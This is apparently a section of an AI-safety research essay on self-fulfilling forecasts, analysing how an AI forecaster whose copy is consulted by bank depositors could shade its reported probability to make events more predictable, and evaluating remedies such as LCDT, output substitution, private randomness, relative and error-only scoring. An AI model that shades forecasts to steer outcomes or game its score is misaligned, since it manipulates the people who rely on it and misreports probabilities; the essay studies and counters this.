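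Heitzig presents his method as a possible rule for the Scaffold in Scientist AI. A neural network would estimate how people would react to each possible answer, and a separate search would find the set to report. The developers would grade the network only on the accuracy of its estimates, and no learning signal would pass back through the search. He notes one remaining difference, which is that a Scaffold releases a single number while his oracle reports a set.

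### Sets that depositors can anticipate

In a footnote, Heitzig says that if the oracle models its report as the result of earlier causes, such as its own parameters, f should treat the report as an intervention and not as evidence. He adds that nothing in the paper depends on the distinction. That is true of his proofs, which work for any reaction function, but the set that the oracle reports can depend on it a great deal. He later explains that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that generates its report, as a predictor does when it has to forecast what its copy will tell depositors.

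Suppose the threshold depositors now have a copy of the whole oracle. They make a run 99.9% likely if the highest number in the copy's answer is above 0.5, and 10% likely if it is lower or the copy refuses to answer.

If the oracle treats its report as an intervention, it assumes that no report changes what the depositors have already read. The reaction function is then 0.10 + 0.899m for every set, where m is now the probability that the copy's answer contains a number above 0.5. Heitzig proves that when the reaction is constant, the answer is a single number. The oracle therefore reports {0.10} if it is sure that the copy gave a low answer, and {0.999} if it is sure that the copy gave a high one. The method was designed to show that several outcomes are possible, but here it shows only one, which depends on what the oracle believes about its own algorithm.

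If the oracle treats its report as evidence, f(C) is the chance of a run when the copy also answers C. The search starts at 0.10, the chance of a run after a refusal. If the copy answered {0.10}, the chance would still be 0.10, so the search stops there and the oracle has no discretion over its answer. The depositors' copy reaches the same answer by the same steps. The depositors leave their money in the bank, and the forecast is correct.

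In this example, the designers' choice of variant still decides whether there is a run. The even-handed variant would report {0.10, 0.999}, because both numbers are self-consistent. The depositors would see a number above 0.5 and withdraw. A designer who chose this variant to avoid favouring either outcome would therefore make a run almost certain.

Another difficulty with treating the report as evidence is that an oracle that knows its own rule assigns zero probability to every answer except the one it will give. Conditioning on any other answer then means dividing zero by zero, a problem Demski and Garrabrant describe. Heitzig avoids this by assuming that the oracle already has an estimate for every answer it might give. He lists as an open question how to produce those estimates when only the answer actually given is followed by an outcome.

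An error in the other estimates can persist. Suppose the network wrongly estimates that a refusal would make the chance of a run 0.6, when the true figure is 0.10. The search starts at 0.6. An answer of 0.6 would frighten the depositors, so the search adds 0.999 and stops at {0.6, 0.999}. The depositors' copy makes the same error and gives the same answer, and a run follows almost every time. These outcomes confirm the network's estimate for {0.6, 0.999} but never test its estimate for a refusal. To test that estimate, the supervisor would have to install a version that refuses to answer and let the depositors copy it.

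## Ways to weaken or remove the remaining incentive

The sealed bank forecast is a good test for a remedy because nobody reads the report itself in time to react to it. The chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.4 × q-hat, and the depositors learn q-hat overnight from their copy of the forecaster. An honest forecaster that allows for their reaction reports 1/3, while an evidential or functional forecaster reports 0. None of the remedies below was tested on this example when it was proposed, so the bank figures are new calculations.

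### Ignoring every consequence

Hudson and Treutlein think the safest forecaster would be consequence-blind, which they equate with following a "lonely" causal decision theory. A forecaster that reasons causally ignores what its report indicates about its copies. If it is also lonely, it ignores its effect on other agents, and a forecast can change things only through other agents.

In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger describe how such an agent would choose. The agent needs a causal graph that marks which nodes are agents' decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then assumes that those agents will respond to a fixed prior over its choices, whatever it chooses. It makes the cuts only while choosing, so it can still learn how people respond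 to it.

One of the test problems for LCDT resembles the forecaster's situation. An agent earns points in each round for matching a human's move, and the last round is worth much more than the others. If the agent got every earlier round wrong, the human copies the agent's last move, so the agent is certain to match. Otherwise the human's last move is random. Causal and evidential agents deliberately fail the earlier rounds to make the last one predictable. An LCDT agent tries to match the human in every round, because it assumes it can't affect the human's last move.

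Loneliness can matter even for the sealed forecast. An ordinary causal forecaster reports 1/3 without it, but only if the forecaster knows it is the original. It may not know this, because the depositors' copy runs on the same data, and Neal's argument about simulated choosers applies to that copy. Suppose a causal forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and its goal in either case is a low loss for the sealed forecast. If it is the copy, its number causes the depositors' reaction. When both instances report q, a small increase in the forecaster's report changes the expected loss by 0.4 − 0.8q per unit if it is the copy, and by 1.2q − 0.4 if it is the original. The average is 0.2q, which is positive for any q above 0, so the forecaster keeps lowering its report until it reaches 0. A lonely forecaster ignores the effect through the depositors, because they are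 agents, and reports 1/3.

Loneliness also helps when some depositors react to a published number. In the earlier example with two groups of depositors, a causal forecaster reports 0.375 when the true chance is 0.388. A lonely forecaster with an accurate prior over its own reports gives 0.4, which is the true chance. If its prior is centred on 0.5, it reports about 0.417 when the true chance is about 0.408.

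All of this depends on labelling the agents correctly. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that their guarantees no longer hold if a model represents a person as a set of mechanisms, none of which counts as an agent. The depositors could cause this problem by having a simple program move their money according to the copy's number. A causal forecaster that might be the copy would then report 0 again, unless it labelled the program as an agent.

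A critic in the post's comments argued that the cuts make the agent's picture of the world incoherent. An LCDT agent deciding whether to burn someone's kite must assume that burning it won't affect what the owner does next, so it could be 99% sure that the kite is gone and 80% sure that the owner is still flying it. Hubinger accepted this because the incoherence appears only while the agent is choosing and doesn't affect what it learns. Another commenter pictured the owner miming with an invisible kite, and warned that such a model could lead to bad decisions. The objection matters less for a forecaster, which only outputs numbers, than for an agent that can take actions like burning a kite.

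Another objection is more serious for a forecaster that works in several steps, such as looking up news before answering. An LCDT agent treats its own later decisions as beyond its control. It has no reason to gather information for later if its prior is that it will do nothing after the current step, but it can make long-term plans again if its prior is that it will keep reasoning as it does now. Shimi and Hubinger also admit that their agent would see no point in asking a person to open a door. They suggest using it to simulate other systems, which is fairly close to forecasting.

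The biggest problem is that nobody knows how to train a forecaster to reason this way. Training on past events can't teach this, because a blind forecaster and one that would use its influence get the same score on those events. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor trained without any reward for consequences is highly unlikely to develop preferences. But such a Predictor would still predict the effects of its own answers, which a lonely forecaster ignores.

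Other recent work has not solved this. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun proposes asking an AI system in August to predict its September answer, which would in turn predict its October forecast of a November election. Developers would reward each answer for matching the next one, and the last for matching the result. This method produces anticipated forecasts by design, since anyone who reads the August answer can make a good guess at September's. Arun mentions LCDT as a possible protection against self-fulfilling forecasts, but says that it has problems and would need modification.

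### Replacing the algorithm's answer

A designer could instead have the forecaster assume that its answer is replaced wherever someone runs or models its algorithm. It is not enough for the forecaster to assume that everyone ignores its output. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), other predictors may still be predicting that output, so what the forecaster would have said can affect its accuracy even if nobody listens.

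Hudson and Treutlein suggest substituting a prior over the forecaster's outputs, or the answer of a simpler oracle. Suppose the designer substitutes 0.5. The forecaster then predicts what would happen if the depositors expected 0.5, and reports 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40. But the depositors have a copy of the algorithm, including the substitution, so they expect 0.40. The true chance of a run is therefore 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.36.

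| Substitute for the copy's answer | Forecaster reports | True chance of a run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.280 |
| 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.440 |

Causal, evidential and functional forecasters all give these reports, because in the altered model no report affects the depositors or provides evidence about them. The error is 0.24 times the substitute's distance from 1/3. With a substitute of 0.5, the report is wrong by 4 percentage points, compared with 20 for an evidential forecaster without the substitution.

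The designer can reduce the error by making the substitution one level deeper. The forecaster then models a copy that assumes the depositors expect 0.5. That copy reports 0.40, so the forecaster reports 0.36, and the true chance is 0.344. Each further level removes 60% of the remaining error but requires the forecaster to model another layer of reasoning.

With the threshold depositors, any substitute up to 0.5 leads to an accurate forecast of 0.10, and any higher one to an accurate forecast of 0.999. The designer therefore decides whether there is a run, and can choose the calm outcome. But for the drivers who avoid a road when they expect a congestion forecast of 0.5 or higher, every substitute leads to a wrong forecast. If the substitute is below 0.5, the forecaster predicts a certain jam, the drivers anticipate this, and the road is empty. If it is 0.5 or higher, the forecaster predicts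 an empty road, and all the drivers take it.

Hudson and Treutlein warn that letting the forecaster influence the choice of a simpler oracle would be risky. It would also be a mistake for a developer to choose the substitute by score, because this would bring some of the shading back. A substitute of 0 has an expected Brier loss of 0.208, which is lower than the 0.222 for the accurate substitute, 1/3.

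In a more radical version, the forecaster imagines that its algorithm returns nothing. It would search its model of the world for every process with the same logical structure as itself and delete each one's output. If depositors whose copy returned nothing behaved as if they had no copy, the forecaster would report 0.2 and the true chance would be 0.28. But depositors might panic if a program that had always worked suddenly returned nothing, and the forecaster would then predict the effects of a panic that doesn't happen in reality.

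This kind of editing is easiest to picture with a mathematical fact. A simulation of the universe could pause whenever anything inside it computes the millionth digit of pi and change the answer to 7. Reference books inside the simulation would then print the wrong digit, and their counts of sevens would be off by one. A bank forecast is harder to edit because it is less clear which other programs are computing the same thing.

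Functional decision theory has the same difficulty, and Yudkowsky and Soares take no position on what computations ultimately are. A functional forecaster needs to identify its copies to take advantage of them, and a designer who wants to stop it needs to identify them too.

The edit can cover too little or too much. Suppose it covers the exact copies, which account for three-quarters of the depositors' reaction, but misses an imitation that produces the same number and accounts for the rest. With a substitute of 0.5, the forecaster thinks the chance of a run is 0.35 + 0.1q. An evidential forecaster then reports 0.375, although the chance under its own model is 0.3875, so a little of the shading remains. An edit that is too broad also changes unrelated programs that use similar calculations, which makes the forecaster wrong about other parts of the world.

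### Removing the forecaster's model of itself

A forecaster that did not know it existed could not reason about its own influence. Hudson and Treutlein think this would make it consequence-blind, but they expect that keeping it ignorant would be difficult and might harm performance. Researchers would need interpretability tools that can find and remove everything the system knows about itself, or training data from which it could not infer that it exists. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for it to infer this.

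*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a milder form of censorship, in which developers remove AI-generated text from the training data but keep what people write about AI, in the hope that the model would never predict an AI system's output. This might control whose writing the model imitates, but it would not determine how the model forecasts the behaviour of depositors, who are people and may have consulted an AI system.

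If the bank forecaster knows nothing about the copy or any similar program, it reports 0.2 and the true chance of a run is 0.28. But a system that studies bank runs may well learn that these depositors consult a program whose predictions come true, even if it doesn't know that the program is a copy of itself. It can then reason that the program's number must equal the chance of a run, and that this chance is 0.2 + 0.4 times the program's number. Only 1/3 satisfies both conditions, so the forecaster finds the self-consistent forecast.

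This is harmless in the linear example, but it may not be with the threshold depositors. Either forecast, 0.10 or 0.999, would prove accurate if given, so the belief that the program is always right doesn't rule out either. Suppose the forecaster thinks the program is equally likely to have given each number, and forecasts by searching for the single most likely story of the day. The story in which the program gives 0.10 and no run follows has a probability of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45. The story in which it gives 0.999 and a run follows has a probability of about 0.4995, so the forecaster reports 0.999. The depositors' copy does the same, and they withdraw their money. The forecaster had no incentive to influence anyone, but it chose the more predictable future because its search method favours likely stories.

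Removing the self-model may also leave the original incentive in place. An evidential forecaster can learn from records of earlier versions that higher reports are correlated with more runs, even without a model of the cause. Researchers would have to remove that association too.

### Adding private randomness

The depositors can anticipate the forecast because the algorithm and the data determine it. The supervisor could make the forecast less predictable by adding a secret random draw to the algorithm that the copy does not have. The depositors would then know what the forecaster usually reports on such data, but not what it reported this morning.

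The effect depends on when the randomness enters. Suppose the forecaster picks a number m, and the supervisor then tosses a coin and either adds 0.1 or subtracts it. The depositors can't predict the coin, but their copy still gives them m. The expected loss is

(m − R(m))² + R(m)(1 − R(m)) + 0.01
= 0.2 + 0.2m² + 0.01.

The extra 0.01 is the variance of the noise and is the same for every m, so an evidential or functional forecaster still gains by picking a low number. The lowest it can pick is 0.1, because with anything lower the coin could take the report below 0. At 0.1, the chance of a run is 0.24 and the expected loss is 0.212, compared with 0.232 for picking 1/3 with the same noise. The coin therefore removes little of the incentive, and it makes every forecast less accurate.

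The draw weakens the incentive more if it affects the forecaster's reasoning before the forecaster settles on a number. An evidential forecaster leaning towards an unusually low report then can't tell whether the reason is its algorithm, which the depositors share, or the draw, which they don't. This weakens the correlation in the same way as ordinary scatter between runs. If the noise and the forecaster's uncertainty about its usual answer both have a standard deviation of 0.1, the best report rises from 0 to 0.278. If the standard deviation of the forecaster's uncertainty is only 0.02, the best report is about 0.331, which is almost honest.

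The incentive remains, however, for a functional forecaster, because it compares whole rules for turning data and random draws into reports. A rule that gives lower reports on average also lowers what the copy shows the depositors. A developer who installs several versions and keeps the best-scoring one would still favour shading, because the noise adds the same amount to every version's expected loss.

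Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would raise the expected Brier loss by 0.04, as much as the shading it was meant to prevent. The supervisor could keep the number without noise for her own use, but if she scored the forecaster on that number, the noise would have no effect.

Private randomness does help with the drivers, for whom no single forecast is self-consistent. If the forecaster picks 0.49 or 0.5 at random and the drivers' copy draws independently, either report is accurate to within a percentage point. If the copy shared the forecaster's draw, the road would always be jammed when the forecaster reported 0.49 and empty when it reported 0.5.

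### Scoring forecasters against one another

The remedies so far change the forecaster or what it knows. Another approach is to change the score. The Brier loss favours predictable days because it includes the term p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, has two or more forecasters answer the same question and gives each one its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the Brier loss, the first one's expected relative loss is

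(q₁ − p)² − (q₂ − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is in both forecasters' losses, so it cancels when the losses are compared. Making the day more predictable helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage.

Suppose the depositors have a copy of only the first forecaster, which reasons evidentially, so that p = 0.2 + 0.4q₁. The first forecaster's best report then depends on its rival.

| Rival | First forecaster reports | True chance of a run |
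|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary Brier loss) | 0 | 0.200 |
| Always reports the true chance | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Always reports 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Always reports 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.440 |
| Exact copy of the first forecaster | Any number | Depends on the report |

A well-informed rival makes the first forecaster honest. But if the rival always reports 0.2, the first forecaster gains by pushing a run's probability away from 0.2. Its own report is then wrong by 16 percentage points, but the rival's by 24.

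This effect is stronger with the threshold depositors. If the rival always reports 0.10, the first forecaster does best to report 0.999 and set off a run, which makes the rival's forecast badly wrong. If the rival always reports 0.999, the first forecaster does best to report 0.10. The incentive disappears only if the rival can work out the first forecaster's report as well as the depositors can. Reports of 0.10 and 0.999 then do equally well, so the first forecaster has no reason to cause or avoid a run.

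Hudson's theorems assume that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which rules out uninformed rivals. They also concern a slightly different task, in which a decision maker asks what would happen under each of several actions and then picks one. Such conditional forecasts can avoid the problem of reactions. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that a correct conditional forecast always exists if the forecast can influence the event only through the variable it is conditional on. In the bank example, the supervisor could ask how likely a run is if the depositors withdraw, and how likely it is if they don't. The anticipated forecast affects a run only through what the depositors do, so it no longer changes the right answers.

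The forecaster can still gain by influencing which condition comes true, because nobody can check its answer for the other one. In an example Hudson takes from Othman and Sandholm, a decision maker wants an outcome that has a 50% chance under one action and a 25% chance under another. A forecaster with a logarithmic score expects −0.69 if it answers honestly and the decision maker takes the first action. If it falsely gives the first action a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, which is easier to predict, and the forecaster's expected score rises to −0.56. Similarly, the bank forecaster could frighten the threshold depositors into withdrawing by claiming that a run was likely even if they stayed.

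Hudson proves that relative scoring removes this incentive if the decision maker follows a suitable rule, such as believing the most favourable forecast for each action. Exaggerating the dangers of the best action then achieves nothing, because a rival can forecast that action's outcome correctly, get the decision maker to take it and earn the better score. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only relative scoring can remove the incentive in this way. But the supervisor can't make the depositors follow such a rule, and they might well believe the more alarming forecast.

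Hudson tested the method on small networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training updates took account of how each prediction changed the decision, which gave the networks an incentive to manipulate it. Networks trained with an ordinary score became very accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but much less accurate about the others, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With relative scoring, accuracy improved for all actions and the results kept improving. Relative scoring also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned to manipulate decisions.

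In some of these experiments, each network's rival was an exact copy of itself. The two always tied, but the network still learned, because the training updates treated the copy's predictions as fixed. An evidential or functional forecaster that recognises its rival as a copy would instead expect the copy to match whatever it reports. Since it expects to tie regardless, it has no incentive to shade its forecast or to be accurate. A developer also couldn't compare versions by their scores against their own copies, because every version would tie. In Hudson's experiments, rivals that gave slightly different predictions reduced manipulation faster and further than exact copies did. More generally, forecasters that reason alike might coordinate their reports, although they can't all gain from it under relative scoring.

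### Scoring only the error

Boeken and colleagues propose a score that removes the reward for predictability without needing a rival forecaster. They prove that ordinary scoring rules generally fail to reward correct forecasts when forecasts can affect events, even if the forecasts are conditional. Their score instead uses an unbiased estimate of the distance between the forecast and the true probabilities that result from it. For the Brier loss, that distance is (q − p)².

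Two independent yes-or-no outcomes with the same probability are enough to provide this estimate, but one is not. The expected value of any score based on one outcome is linear in p, but (q − p)² is quadratic. Suppose the forecaster gives one number for two similar banks, and y₁ and y₂ are each 1 if that bank has a run and 0 if it doesn't. The product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) has an expected value of exactly (q − p)². With a forecast of 1/3, the product is about 0.11 if neither bank has a run, −0.22 if one does and 0.44 if both do. If the true chance is also 1/3, its expected value is zero.

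If the depositors of both banks have the copy, an evidential or functional forecaster with this score minimises (0.6q − 0.2)² and reports 1/3. A developer who installs several versions and keeps the one with the lowest loss also ends up with the honest version. In this example, the score is more robust than the other remedies because it works for every kind of forecaster and nobody has to identify the copies. However, the depositors still react, and with the threshold depositors, 0.10 and 0.999 tie.

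Two independent outcomes are hard to find in practice because bank runs spread. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes at the two banks, the expected score becomes (q − p)² + ρp(1 − p), and some of the reward for predictability returns. With a correlation of 0.3, the evidential forecaster reports about 0.269 when the true chance is about 0.308. If a run at either bank always causes a run at the other, the correlation is 1, the score is the ordinary Brier loss, and the forecaster reports 0 again.
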